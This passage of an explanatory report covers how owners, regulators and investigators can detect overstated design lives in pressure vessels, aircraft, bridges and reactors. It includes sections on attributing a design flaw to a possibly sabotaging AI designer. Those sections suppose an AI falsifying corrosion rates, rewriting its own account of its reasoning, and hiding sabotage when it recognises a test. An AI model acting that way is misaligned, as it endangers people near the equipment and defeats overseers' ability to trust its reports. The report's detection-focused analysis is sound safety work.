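All of these times are well before year 10, when corrosion uses up the 3 mm allowance. But they depend on the measurement errors being independent. If a badly calibrated gauge reads 0.2 mm too high at every point on the second visit, averaging more points will not help, and the error will hide a year of excess corrosion.

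Averaging can also hide local damage. If one of the ten points loses 0.3 mm a year and the other nine behave as predicted, the gap takes about 11 years to show in the average, and by then the bad point has used up its allowance. The owner should also check each point separately. But ten separate checks have about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one false alarm on a sound vessel.

An early baseline inspection makes later readings much more useful, because steel mills sometimes deliver plate slightly thicker than ordered. If the wall starts at 13.5 mm and nobody measures it, an owner who compares later readings with the 13 mm on the drawing will see no excess loss for the first 2.5 years.

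A gauge reading can reveal unexpectedly fast wear early if the mechanic compares it with the predicted wear. If the bearing in the earlier example wears three times as fast as predicted, its first annual reading will be 0.3 mm instead of 0.1 mm. The 0.2 mm difference is four times the assumed gauge error, but the reading is still within the 0.35 mm wear limit, so a mechanic who checks only the limit will return the bearing to service. The owner therefore needs the designer's predicted reading for each check as well as the limit.

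### Waiting for the first fatigue failure

With fatigue, the first clear sign of a false life may be a broken part. Reliability engineers often describe how the lives of similar parts vary with the Weibull distribution, named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull:

F = 1 − exp[−(t / η)^β]

F is the fraction of parts that have failed by time t. The characteristic life, η, is the time by which 63% have failed. The shape, β, describes how closely the parts' lifetimes cluster. A shape of 4 gives few early failures and then a rapidly rising number.

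Suppose the designer claims a characteristic life of 60 years when the truth is 20, and both figures go with a shape of 4. This is the same threefold error as in the corrosion example. In a fleet of 100 parts that all enter service together, the expected number of failures is 100 × F:

| Year | Failures expected at the true life | Failures expected at the claimed life |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.005 |
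| 6.3 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 27 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 63 | 1.2 |

The owners should expect one failure by about year 6.3, although there is a 37% chance of none by then. A failure that early would be strong evidence against the claim, because it would have only about a 1% chance if the claim were right.

The maker could still reply that the lives vary more than expected. With a characteristic life of 60 years and a shape parameter of 2 instead of 4, one failure by year 6.3 would be normal. Telling the two explanations apart takes more failures. By year 10, about three are expected if the maker is right and six if the stated life was false.

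The first failure comes sooner in a larger fleet, but not in proportion to the fleet's size. Early failures increase with roughly the fourth power of time, so having ten times as many parts brings the first expected failure forward only from 6.3 years to 3.6. Fleets also build up gradually, which delays the first failure. If ten parts enter service each year for ten years, the first failure is expected about nine years after the first delivery.

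Someone also has to collect failure reports from the different owners. If 50 owners have two parts each, the average owner sees about 0.12 failures by year 10 and has no reason to suspect a pattern.

### Checking the loads, the temperature and the metal

Engineers can detect a false load or temperature in a life calculation before any damage appears by measuring the real value in service. They can work out the actual stress in a working part from strain gauge readings. The larger loads on the bracket described earlier occur nearly 50 times a week, so a week of recording would expose a load history that omitted them.

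A thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) fixed to a boiler tube can show within days of full operation that the metal runs 10 °C hotter than the designer assumed. In the earlier creep example, that difference halved the life.

A short recording cannot reveal loads that occur once in ten years, such as those from a severe storm. The gauge also has to be in the right place. If the engineer chooses its position from the designer's own stress calculation, an error in that calculation could also leave the overstressed corner unmeasured. Load monitoring also cannot find a fault in the metal. Pratt & Whitney's contaminated discs could have run at the expected loads and temperatures.

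To check the metal, engineers need samples that are older or more damaged than the rest. Nuclear operators use surveillance specimens. Neutrons from a reactor's core gradually make the steel of its pressure vessel more brittle, so operators seal small pieces of similar steel in capsules and hang them inside the vessel, usually closer to the core than the wall is. They withdraw the capsules at intervals and break the specimens in a laboratory. If the specimens receive neutrons twice as fast as the wall, those withdrawn in year 10 indicate the wall's likely condition in year 20.

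The method also works well for corrosion, although brittleness from neutrons is a different kind of damage from corrosion, wear, fatigue and creep. A plant can leave coupons in a running vessel and weigh one every year. As in any accelerated test, a faster dose may not do quite the same damage as a slow one. The specimens must also match the component's steel. Coupons with plenty of silicon would have given false reassurance about the low-silicon pipe that burst at Richmond.

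Airlines and manufacturers can learn about a whole fleet by dismantling the aircraft that has flown the most. The FAA defines a teardown inspection as taking the structure apart and examining it with dyes, magnification, ultrasound or destructive tests. This can find cracks too small for a normal inspection. One airframe can provide a large sample, because the same detail repeats at hundreds of rivet holes. But all those holes share one aircraft's history and often the same batches of metal, so a teardown can miss a problem that affects only some aircraft.

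Inspectors can check for creep during a shutdown by copying the surface of metal that runs hot in service. They polish and etch a small patch, press a softened plastic film onto it and examine the film under a microscope. This replica shows whether holes have formed between the metal's grains and whether they have begun to join into cracks. If holes appear in year 5 of a supposed 30-year life, the owner has good reason to recheck the temperature and the creep rating. A clean replica doesn't rule out damage, because damage in a welded joint can start beneath the surface. Inspectors can also measure a pipe's diameter repeatedly to see how fast the pipe is stretching.

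### Sensors that stay in place

Structural health monitoring uses permanently attached sensors to look for damage between inspections, so in principle it could find damage without waiting for the next one. Most evidence on how small a crack these sensors can find comes from laboratory tests.

Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, analysed tests of three kinds of crack sensor. In each test, a machine loaded metal specimens repeatedly while cracks grew from starter notches near the sensors:

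- Piezoelectric sensors send ultrasonic waves through the metal and pick up changes in the waves that reach them.
- Carbon nanotube sensors are conducting films whose electrical resistance changes when a crack opens beneath them.
- Vacuum sensors have fine channels against the metal, some at low pressure, and a crack lets air leak between them.

The table gives the crack length that each sensor should detect at least 90% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence. The last column applies these lengths to the earlier Paris-law example, in which a crack grows from 1 mm to 25 mm and then breaks the part.

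| Sensor | Specimens | Length found 90% of the time | Share of the growth period left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piezoelectric | 13 | 6.6–8.2 mm | 19–24% |
| Carbon nanotube | 19 | 1.4–6.9 mm | 23–81% |
| Vacuum | 10 | 2.4–4.5 mm | 34–56% |

The ranges come from applying different statistical models to the same data. Every crack in the nanotube test was detected by the time it was about 1.5 mm long. The 6.9 mm figure comes from a model that fitted the data poorly, while the models that fitted well gave 1.4 to 1.7 mm. But for the vacuum sensors, the most pessimistic model was among the best fits. With so few specimens, a checker should ask which model produced the claimed figure and what the other models gave.

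Detection figures mean little without the false-alarm rate. A lower alarm threshold detects shorter cracks, but noise triggers more false alarms. The piezoelectric test used a threshold high enough to make the chance of a false alarm effectively zero, which partly explains why its crack lengths in the table are longer. Xia and colleagues say that detection methods can be validly compared only at equal false-alarm rates.

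Frequent readings produce more false alarms. If each of 100 sensors has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm at every daily reading, the owner can expect more than 35 false alarms a year. Staff may start to ignore them, or raise the threshold and lose the early warning.

The laboratory tests also could not show how well the sensors would work after years on an aircraft. Xia and colleagues list ageing sensors, deteriorating adhesive, repainting and temperature among the things that can change a reading, and say that detection must work as well after one, five or ten years of flight as it did at the start. If sensors are meant to reveal that a claimed 20-year design life is false, the assumption about how long the sensors themselves will last therefore needs checking too.

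Monitoring a whole structure is harder still. Damage usually makes a bridge less stiff, which lowers its natural frequencies of vibration, but temperature also shifts them. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) develops a correction for temperature using measurements from the KW51 railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium. This could reduce false alarms and make real damage easier to detect. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that weather, changes in use and faulty sensors can mask both slow ageing and sudden damage. Slow damage seems especially easy to mistake for the drift of an ageing sensor.

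Even an accurate sensor can warn too late if the alarm threshold is badly chosen. Li, Beck and colleagues point out in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) that damage may already have occurred by the time a reading passes a fixed limit. Their method predicts the risk of failure and compares the costs of closing the bridge and leaving it open. In a simplified example, if an unnecessary closure costs $1 million and a collapse costs $1 billion, the manager should close the bridge once the chance of collapse before the next decision exceeds one in 1,000. The full method also accounts for what the manager could learn by waiting, and updates the threshold as new data arrive.

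Li and colleagues report that the method gave warnings before severe consequences in two case studies, one of a fracturing steel truss member and one of a failing stay cable. A checker who uses such a method should find out where its starting estimates came from, because a crack-growth rate copied from the designer could make the predicted risk too low until enough measurements accumulate to correct it.

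Some tools make visual inspection easier instead. *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025) describes a "smart paint" with tiny capsules of dye that outline a fatigue crack as it grows. It also describes acoustic emission, which picks up the elastic waves that deforming steel gives off, as particularly effective at detecting fatigue.

AI can also look for cracks in photographs. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, tested a neural network on 239 photographs of cracks of known length. For cracks shorter than 150 mm, it did better than two published estimates of how well people find cracks by eye. But inspectors had already found these cracks and marked them on the steel, which is how the researchers knew their lengths. The test therefore could not measure how often the network finds cracks that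 inspectors miss, and the marks may have made the cracks easier to find.

Earlier results were mixed. Kompanets and colleagues cite a case study in which an inspector found 90% of cracks with a computer's help and 60% without it. In another, a program scored about 90% on a standard measure of accuracy but classified most surface irregularities as cracks.

Some of the most relevant in-service experience comes from helicopters, many of which carry equipment that monitors vibration in their gearboxes and rotors. *Reduction in accidents caused by failures of critical rotor and rotor drive*, a proposal from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, says that this monitoring has improved the detection of early faults but that the existing guidance on it is insufficient. The British *G WNSR Safety Recommendation Document*, updated in January 2026, records that the regulator acknowledged collecting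 more data as one of the main challenges. Leoni, Palman and Tanelli credit these systems with significantly reducing accidents but describe their high false-alarm rate as a limitation.

### Rules that reopen old assumptions

Someone may have to re-examine a life assumption even if no sensor or inspection has found a problem. For large airliners, the main deadline is the limit of validity, a number of flight cycles or hours beyond which an aircraft may not operate unless the FAA approves an extension. FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) introduced this limit to prevent widespread fatigue damage, in which many small cracks in similar parts of the structure together make it too weak.

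In April 1988, small cracks along a joint in the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 linked up, and a large section tore away in flight. According to the FAA, the aircraft type already had a mandatory programme of extra inspections, but the programme included no special search for cracks at many places at once. Engineers had expected the skin to flap open and release the cabin pressure safely, which would have made the damage obvious.

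To set a limit of validity, the manufacturer must show through tests and analysis that widespread fatigue damage will not occur before an aircraft reaches that limit. It also uses service records and teardowns of heavily used aircraft, if they exist. It must also give the FAA its assumptions about operating loads, which lets a checker compare them with recorded flights.

The manufacturer may need to schedule inspections and replacements before the limit. In an FAA example, inspections start at one third of the time by which half the fleet would have widespread fatigue damage if nobody intervened. Operators must modify or replace the structure at half that time, or at one third if inspections cannot reliably find the cracks.

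These factors would give little protection against the false life in the Weibull example. Based on the claimed life, half the parts would fail by year 55, so inspections would start in year 18. By then, half the parts would already have failed if they followed the true life. The requirement for test evidence is therefore the more important safeguard, as long as the tests don't rest on the same false assumption.

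Airlines can start flying a newer design before its full-scale fatigue test is complete, but no aircraft may exceed half the cycles that the test structure has accumulated. This limit relies on the test structure being representative. The Comet's test section survived about 18,000 pressurisations, so the rule would have allowed about 9,000 flights, many more than either lost aircraft made.

If inspectors find cracks, the manufacturer should reassess when to replace the structure and bring the date forward if necessary. Extending the limit usually requires new evidence, which may include another full-scale fatigue test. The FAA suggests allowing about four years for this.

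For designs that already existed, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limit of validity* (2012) applies only to turbine-powered transport aircraft above 75,000 pounds (34 tonnes), which leaves out many older business jets and regional aircraft. The manufacturer also does not have to consider most repairs and alterations when it sets the limit, although other FAA rules require inspections of many of them.

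In US nuclear power, operators review every time-limited aging analysis when they renew a reactor's licence, which initially lasts up to 40 years. According to the eCFR, the operator must show that each analysis remains valid for the extra years, project it to the end of them, or show that the effects of ageing will be managed during them. EPRI's *Examples of TLAA Evaluations using 10 CFR 54.21(c)(1)* includes a reactor building crane whose analysis of repeated loading remained valid for the longer period.

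The first two options can preserve a false life assumption. Suppose a nozzle's Miner's sum, which predicts failure at 1, is calculated to be 0.6 after 40 years. Projecting it to 60 years gives 0.9, which still looks acceptable. But if the designer underestimated the stress by 10% and the stress-life exponent is 5, the true sum will be about 1.4. A checker could find the error by comparing the assumed stresses and cycles with plant records, but not by repeating the projection.

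The renewal review also focuses on long-lived items. The NRC excludes items that operators replace after a qualified life or a specified time, so it would not normally re-examine a replacement interval that was too long. According to NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Safety*, an analysis counts as time-limited only if the plant's current licensing basis contains or refers to it. A false corrosion rate in a supplier's own files could therefore stay off the list of time-limited analyses.

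Many other countries, including France and Britain, require periodic safety reviews of nuclear plants, typically every ten years. The operator compares the plant's condition and safety case with current standards and knowledge, so new evidence about a material can lead it to redo an old calculation long before the licence or design life ends. In the Weibull example, though, about six of the 100 parts would already have failed by the first review. Ten-year reviews work best if engineers also collect load and material data between them.

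Most other equipment has no comparable deadline for re-examining its design life. Inspection codes for pressure vessels require owners to update the corrosion rate when they measure the wall, but generally don't set a date for rechecking the original fatigue or creep calculation. Bridge inspectors mostly look for visible damage. Ordinary factory machinery, pumps and consumer products may have no rule requiring either updated measurements or a recheck of the calculations, and their owners often never receive the calculations behind the stated life.

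## After a late failure, can anyone tell sabotage from error?

Investigators usually can't tell sabotage from error if the broken part is all they have. Failure analysis is a good way to establish how a component failed and where the damage began. But evidence of intent is mostly in documents, software and people's memories, and the component often outlasts these.

### What the broken part can show

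Investigators normally start with the fracture surface. A fatigue crack often leaves curved lines called beach marks, which spread out from where the crack started, so investigators can follow them back to that point. An electron microscope may also show much finer ridges, each left by a single load cycle, and their spacing gives the crack's growth rate. Creep leaves holes between the metal's grains, and corrosion leaves deposits whose chemistry can identify the fluid responsible. A laboratory then compares the part's dimensions, composition and hardness with the drawing.

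This can reveal a departure from the drawing decades after manufacture. If the part matches the drawing, the fault may be in the design, which is much harder to investigate. Suppose the example vessel with the 13 mm wall bursts. A laboratory can measure the remaining wall and work out that it lost 0.3 mm a year, but it can't tell from the steel that the designer assumed 0.1 mm a year, or why.

The San Onofre investigators could trace much of the velocity error to one wrong distance because Mitsubishi's reports gave both that distance and the right one. Those reports were only about four years old when the first tube leaked. Similarly, the altered test cards were the evidence of fraud at Bradken, since weak steel can also come from an honest mistake.

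### The F-15C that broke in two

On 2 November 2007, an F-15C fighter of the Missouri Air National Guard broke apart during a training flight. The pilot, Major Stephen Stilwell, ejected and survived with a dislocated shoulder and a shattered arm. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force examines whether F-15 maker is liable for crash* says that McDonnell Douglas built the aircraft in 1980, while FlightGlobal says it was delivered in 1982.

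The cause was a longeron, one of four metal beams that help hold the cockpit to the rest of the fuselage. Buzanowski reports in *Air Force leaders discuss F-15 accident, future* that Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, identified the failed longeron and the Air Force Research Laboratory confirmed the finding. The drawing called for a flat section 0.090 to 0.110 inches thick. According to FlightGlobal, it was as thin as 0.039 inches, just under a millimetre, where a machine tool had cut too deeply into its underside. A fatigue crack started there and spread to the thicker edges that carried most of the load. The edges broke in a hard turn, and the other three longerons could not hold the aircraft together.

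Fox News' *Air Force Report Details F-15 Disintegration at 18,000 Feet* quotes the accident board's finding of "clear and convincing evidence" for this physical cause, the failure of the longeron. Air Combat Command's *F-15 accident report released* (2008) adds that the board found nothing in the pilot's actions or local maintenance that had contributed.

The Air Force grounded its F-15s and measured 168 points on the upper longerons of each older aircraft. It found cracks in nine more aircraft and manufacturing defects in another 182, although none of the parts was as thin as the one that failed. About 40% of the older aircraft had bad parts. These aircraft dated from 1978 to 1985 and were at several bases, so the Air Force could not isolate a single source. The head of the investigation called the pattern "random", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Air Combat Command's *ACC issues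 latest release from stand down for F-15s* (2008) reports that 149 grounded aircraft were cleared to fly in February, subject to inspections tailored to each one, while the nine with cracks stayed grounded.

The scattered defects seem to fit careless machining and weak inspection better than a deliberate act, and none of the published accounts suggests sabotage. But defects spread over seven years could still be deliberate, since one person at Bradken falsified results for 32 years.

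Establishing who was responsible was much harder. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Who’s to Blame?* reports that McDonnell Douglas had put its acceptance forms on microfiche, but papers had since gone missing, so the longeron's origin was hard to trace. The Air Force also had to search decades-old contracts to find out whether the maker was still liable.

Age gave the maker a possible defence. General John Corley, who ran Air Combat Command, emphasised that the faulty longeron had been under stress for about 25 years. The Los Angeles Times reports that F-15s were first designed for 4,000 flight hours and later upgraded to 8,000, and this one had flown about 6,000. But overuse is a weak explanation for the longeron's failure. Engineers expected it to last 31,000 hours, and it failed after the equivalent of 11,000, a figure that allows for the extra strain of combat manoeuvres.

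Stilwell sued Boeing, claiming, according to Courthouse News, that the company had failed to notify the military of the defect. Proving this would require evidence of what the company knew, which thickness measurements cannot provide.

The government's own case ended in September 2012, when Boeing agreed to give the Air Force $1 million worth of new longerons. The lost aircraft had cost $41.7 million. According to AVweb's *IG*, a news report on the settlement, Boeing did not admit liability.

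The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD IG, 2012) describes the Boeing parts as "defective or non-conforming" and does not allege that anyone knew. The report's previous entry concerns flares that could ignite if dropped from less than three feet. The government alleged that the maker, ATK, had delivered them "knowingly", and ATK agreed to pay $21 million and provide $15.9 million of services. A whistleblower had brought that case and, as at Bradken, an insider could help to show what the company knew, whereas the F-15 investigators had a 25-year-old beam and incomplete files.

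The F-15 investigators also had the advantage of a correct drawing to compare the longeron with. If a designer had specified 0.039 inches, every longeron would have matched its drawing, and investigators would have had to look for the reason in the design calculations.

### The records an investigator would need

To attribute a flaw to an AI designer, investigators would need at least five kinds of record:

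- **The model version**, including any extra training, so that they can run the same system again.
- **The instructions**, including project files, which may show that a person asked for a thin wall, that the objective rewarded one, or that an outsider planted a command.
- **The intermediate calculations**, which may show that the AI had a better value before it chose the one in the design.
- **Reviewers' changes**, in case a person altered the figure afterwards.
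- **Tool logs**, which may show that a simulation program returned a false result, as programs infected with fast16 did.

The intermediate calculations are the best evidence of intent. If the AI found a corrosion rate of 0.3 mm a year in the plant's records and then entered 0.1 mm without giving a reason, an honest mistake becomes less likely. Investigators would still have to work out whether the AI lowered the rate to save steel or to make the vessel fail. A model's written reasoning may help, but it isn't always an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

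Investigators could repeat the design many times with the original model and instructions, changing one condition at a time. If the low rate disappears when they remove the cost target, the AI was probably trimming the allowance to meet that target. If the low rate appears only when the AI believes that a failure would hurt someone, that is much stronger evidence of sabotage. As with other tests, finding no sign of sabotage would not rule it out if the model might have recognised the experiment.

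Few rules require anyone to keep such records for as long as the equipment lasts. The retention periods below come from European Union law on pressure equipment and on AI, US rules for aircraft manufacturers, and the API 510 inspection code.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file for pressure equipment, including results of design calculations | Manufacturer | 10 years after the equipment goes on the market |
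| Quality records for aircraft parts | Manufacturer | 5 years, or 10 for critical components |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk AI system | Provider and user | 6 months |
| Design and inspection records of a pressure vessel | Owner | The vessel's time in service |

The manufacturer of the example vessel could therefore discard its technical file in year 10, when corrosion uses up the allowance. An AI tool that only proposes a wall thickness may not count as high-risk, so even the six-month rule might not apply. AI companies have commonly deleted business customers' prompts and outputs after about 30 days unless the customer arranged otherwise.

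Some models may be preserved longer than their logs. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That would help investigators rerun an old design task if someone had kept the instructions.

A buyer can close most of this gap by asking for the full log at handover and storing it with the vessel's other records. Storing the log for one design costs little compared with the vessel. Software outside the AI's control should write the log, because an AI willing to falsify a corrosion rate might also falsify its account of how it chose that rate.

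### Ten errors out of ten

Investigators who lack a log can look for a pattern across many designs. Suppose they find errors in ten of an AI designer's assumptions about service life, and all ten errors make the equipment less safe. If honest errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024.

This test assumes that honest errors are equally likely in either direction, and they may not be. A designer under pressure to save cost or weight has a reason to recheck a figure that adds metal and to accept one that removes it. An optimiser can produce the same pattern without any intent to cause a failure.

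The table shows how much this matters, assuming that one AI designer in 100 is a saboteur and that a saboteur's errors always fall on the unsafe side.

| Share of honest errors on the unsafe side | Chance that an honest designer makes ten out of ten | Chance that a designer with ten out of ten is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 80% | 11% | 9% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |

Investigators therefore need to know which way other designers tend to err under the same pressure. If human engineers on similar projects make 80% of their errors on the unsafe side, ten unsafe errors out of ten from an AI are only mildly suspicious.

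The ten errors also have to be independent. If the AI took all ten corrosion rates from one faulty table, it repeated a single error, and the chance that all ten are on the unsafe side is one in two.

Investigators could also find a pattern of unsafe errors only because of how they chose the cases. A wall that is too thick doesn't burst, so a collection of failures will contain almost only unsafe errors. The F-15 inspections had a similar limitation. An aircraft stayed grounded if any point on a longeron was thinner than the drawing allowed, so a count of grounded aircraft could not show how many longerons were too thick. A fair test would sample designs at random, including those of equipment that is still working well.

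Errors that save no money are more informative. Putting a thickness-monitoring point on a fast-corroding piece of pipe costs about the same as putting one on a slow-corroding piece, so pressure to cut costs would not explain why an AI kept choosing the slow ones. There may still be an innocent reason, as there was for Chevron's focus on fittings at Richmond.

### When the time to sue runs out

Courts need less proof than an investigator trying to establish an AI's motive. Under product liability law, an injured person often has to show only that a product was defective and caused the harm, but the claim must also be filed before the legal deadline.

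A statute of limitations usually gives people a few years to sue, counted from the injury or from when they could have discovered its cause. A statute of repose runs from a fixed event, such as the completion of a building, and can expire before anything has gone wrong. Most US states have one for construction, and a common period is ten years, which is what California allows for hidden defects that damage property.

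For small aircraft, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims against manufacturers 18 years after delivery to the first buyer. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not in scheduled passenger service. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period.

In the earlier example of a fleet of 100 parts with an overstated fatigue life, about six would fail within ten years and 48 within 18 years. A ten-year limit would therefore bar claims for 94 of the 100 failures, and an 18-year limit would bar claims for 52.

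The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, and digital files that control a manufacturing machine as products. A written corrosion estimate may not be covered, because the directive does not treat information alone as a product.

The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market or into service, although a substantial modification restarts the period. The limit is 25 years if the victim could not sue within ten because the injury was slow to appear, as with a disease that develops long after exposure. A defect that takes years to cause an injury does not qualify for the longer limit. If the example vessel burst in year 15 and burned a worker, the injury would be immediate, so the ten-year limit would still apply.

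Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. But the duty covers only evidence at the company's disposal, which excludes a log it deleted years earlier.

Evidence of intent can sometimes allow a claim after the time limit has passed. California's ten-year limit does not protect wilful misconduct or fraudulent concealment. The 18-year aviation limit does not apply if a manufacturer knowingly misled the FAA about required safety information and this caused the accident. It is unclear how these exceptions would apply if an AI designer had the correct value but nobody at the company did.

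### Who answers for the design

Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin (2026) warn in the legal news service Law360 that AI is already doing substantive work on design and construction projects, often without anyone considering the liability. Professional bodies have mostly responded that the licensed person remains responsible.

Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, compares the positions of four US bodies: the American Institute of Architects, the national council of architectural licensing boards (NCARB), a joint council of licensing bodies for several design professions (ICOR), and the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers. All four hold that AI does not replace professional judgement and that a qualified person must review its output. Their publications differ in legal force and do not set one nationally binding method for architects to check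 AI output.

The central idea is responsible control. Its legal definition varies by state, but the professional generally needs authority over the work and enough knowledge to evaluate it. According to Legal 500, an architect doesn't have to understand all of a tool's inner workings, but should be able to test its output, recognise its limits and withhold approval. Accepting the output without evaluating it is not responsible control. For a pressure vessel, the output to evaluate includes the corrosion rate as well as the wall thickness.

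Legal 500 recommends recording what the machine contributed, how someone tested it, which source they used, who checked it and what they found. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody did the check, but it leaves the firm relying on memory. Insurers may also ask for these records. Keeping them does not protect a firm from liability, and they mainly show whether the professional took reasonable care. Evidence of care doesn't establish whether the AI sabotaged the design or made an honest error, because a careful engineer could have approved a sabotaged design and a careless one could have missed an honest error.

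The records also have to outlast the people who made them. An engineer who approves the example vessel at age 50 will be 75 when its wall is thin enough to yield at normal working pressure.

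## What does a failure-free record say about an AI designer?

Most designs that an AI produces will not have failed yet, so their owners have to judge the designer by a record without failures. Suppose an AI designer set the fatigue lives of 500 components and none has broken. How much this counts in the AI's favour depends mainly on how long the components have been in service, and after two years it counts for almost nothing.

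### The rule of three

If n independent trials all succeed, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure in each trial is at most about 3/n. If that chance is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

For 500 components with no failures in two years, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the chance that a component fails in its first two years. It doesn't limit the chance of later failure. In the earlier Weibull example, the designer claimed a characteristic life of 60 years when the true value was 20. Even with a 20-year life, only 0.01% of components fail in the first two years, so the clean record fits the false claim and the truth about equally well.

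Pooling the components' running time works only if a component is as likely to fail in its first year as in its twentieth, which is not true of fatigue. The 500 components have accumulated 1,000 component-years, so the rule would give an upper limit of three failures per 1,000 component-years, or about 6% of the components over 20 years. In the example, 63% fail by then.

Even where pooling works, it may not help enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait about 1.1 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running. These figures assume a constant chance of failure. If the chance changes over time, testers have to measure it at every age that matters, which takes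 even longer. Butler and Finelli note that software faults are present from the start, whereas hardware can wear out. A false degradation allowance is a fault present from the start that causes failures as the hardware ages.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what an assessor with no prior beliefs should conclude from a clean record. If a system with a constant failure rate has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

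t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A pressure vessel that has run for two years without a failure would have a 10% chance of lasting another 18. That forecast is too pessimistic, because engineers know a lot about pressure vessels, but it shows how little evidence the two years provide. Most of an owner's confidence in a young vessel comes from trusting the design calculation, and that trust can't be assumed when the question is whether the designer falsified the calculation.

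### The record after two years and after five

The usual way to weigh such a record is a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the record if the life is short, divided by its probability if the life is long. With a Weibull shape of 4, the chance that none of n components has failed by year t is

exp[−n × (t / η)⁴]

where η is the characteristic life. For 500 components after two years:

- short life: exp[−500 × (2/20)⁴] = exp(−0.05) = 0.951
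- long life: exp[−500 × (2/60)⁴] = exp(−0.0006) = 0.999

The ratio is 0.95, so the record is nearly as likely under the short life as under the long one. After five years:

- short life: exp[−500 × (5/20)⁴] = exp(−1.95) = 0.142
- long life: exp[−500 × (5/60)⁴] = exp(−0.024) = 0.976

The ratio is now about 0.15, which is fairly good evidence against the short life. Multiplying the odds of a short life by this ratio gives the updated odds. The last column below shows the result for an owner who initially put the probability of a short life at 10%.

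| Years without failure | Failures expected at the short life | Likelihood ratio | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.15 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

These figures assume a large fleet that entered service all at once. With 50 components, the ratio after five years would be 0.82. The comparison also covers only two possible lives. Five years without a failure are about 0.91 times as likely if the true life is 40 years as if it is 60, so the record is only weak evidence that the designer did not overstate the life by half.

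### Starting from weaker beliefs

The 10% starting suspicion was a guess. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method dating from 2011. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can support, rather than a complete set. The method then finds the least favourable complete set consistent with those beliefs.

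Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that no more than one of an AI's designs in 10,000 has a dangerously low allowance, and wants to be confident that the true figure is at most one in 100. In the least favourable case, the 90% sits at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 100. After n sound designs, the assessor's confidence is

0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

This gives 91% after 10 designs, 96% after 100 and 99.9% after 500. But the worst case depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst case for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism. An owner may care more about the chance of no failures in the next ten years. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out worst cases for predictions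 of that kind.

A design should count as sound only once it is old enough for a bad allowance to have become apparent. Littlewood and Strigini consider how far a design method's unbroken record of success justifies trust in a new product. Assuming no prior knowledge of the success rate, they put the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, an AI designer with 5,000 finished designs and no known failures appears to have a 99.98% chance of success on the next one. If only ten of those designs are old enough to judge, the chance is 92%.

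The record also needs enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show when a self-driving car's software failed but not how. They found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A maintenance log could mislead owners in a similar way if it recorded only broken parts, because a part scrapped for an early crack would count as a success.

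### Shared errors and selected designs

All these calculations treat the designs as independent trials, but designs from one AI model can share an error. If the model took the corrosion rates for 500 vessels from ten tables, the owner has tested only ten tables. Even if all 500 vessels are old and sound, the 95% upper limit on the share of such tables that are bad is about a quarter.

Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor doubts that outcomes are independent and starts with too little confidence in a system, a growing record without failures can eventually reduce that confidence. This is because a poor system would also produce a long run without failures if its successes and failures came in long streaks.

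Using several designers or checkers reduces shared errors without removing them. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than chance would explain. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. For AI systems that build and check software, *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that two agents running on the same model may share errors because they share training data, even if neither sees the other's work. It treats the size of this effect as an open question.

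A clean record can't easily show that two checkers are independent either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

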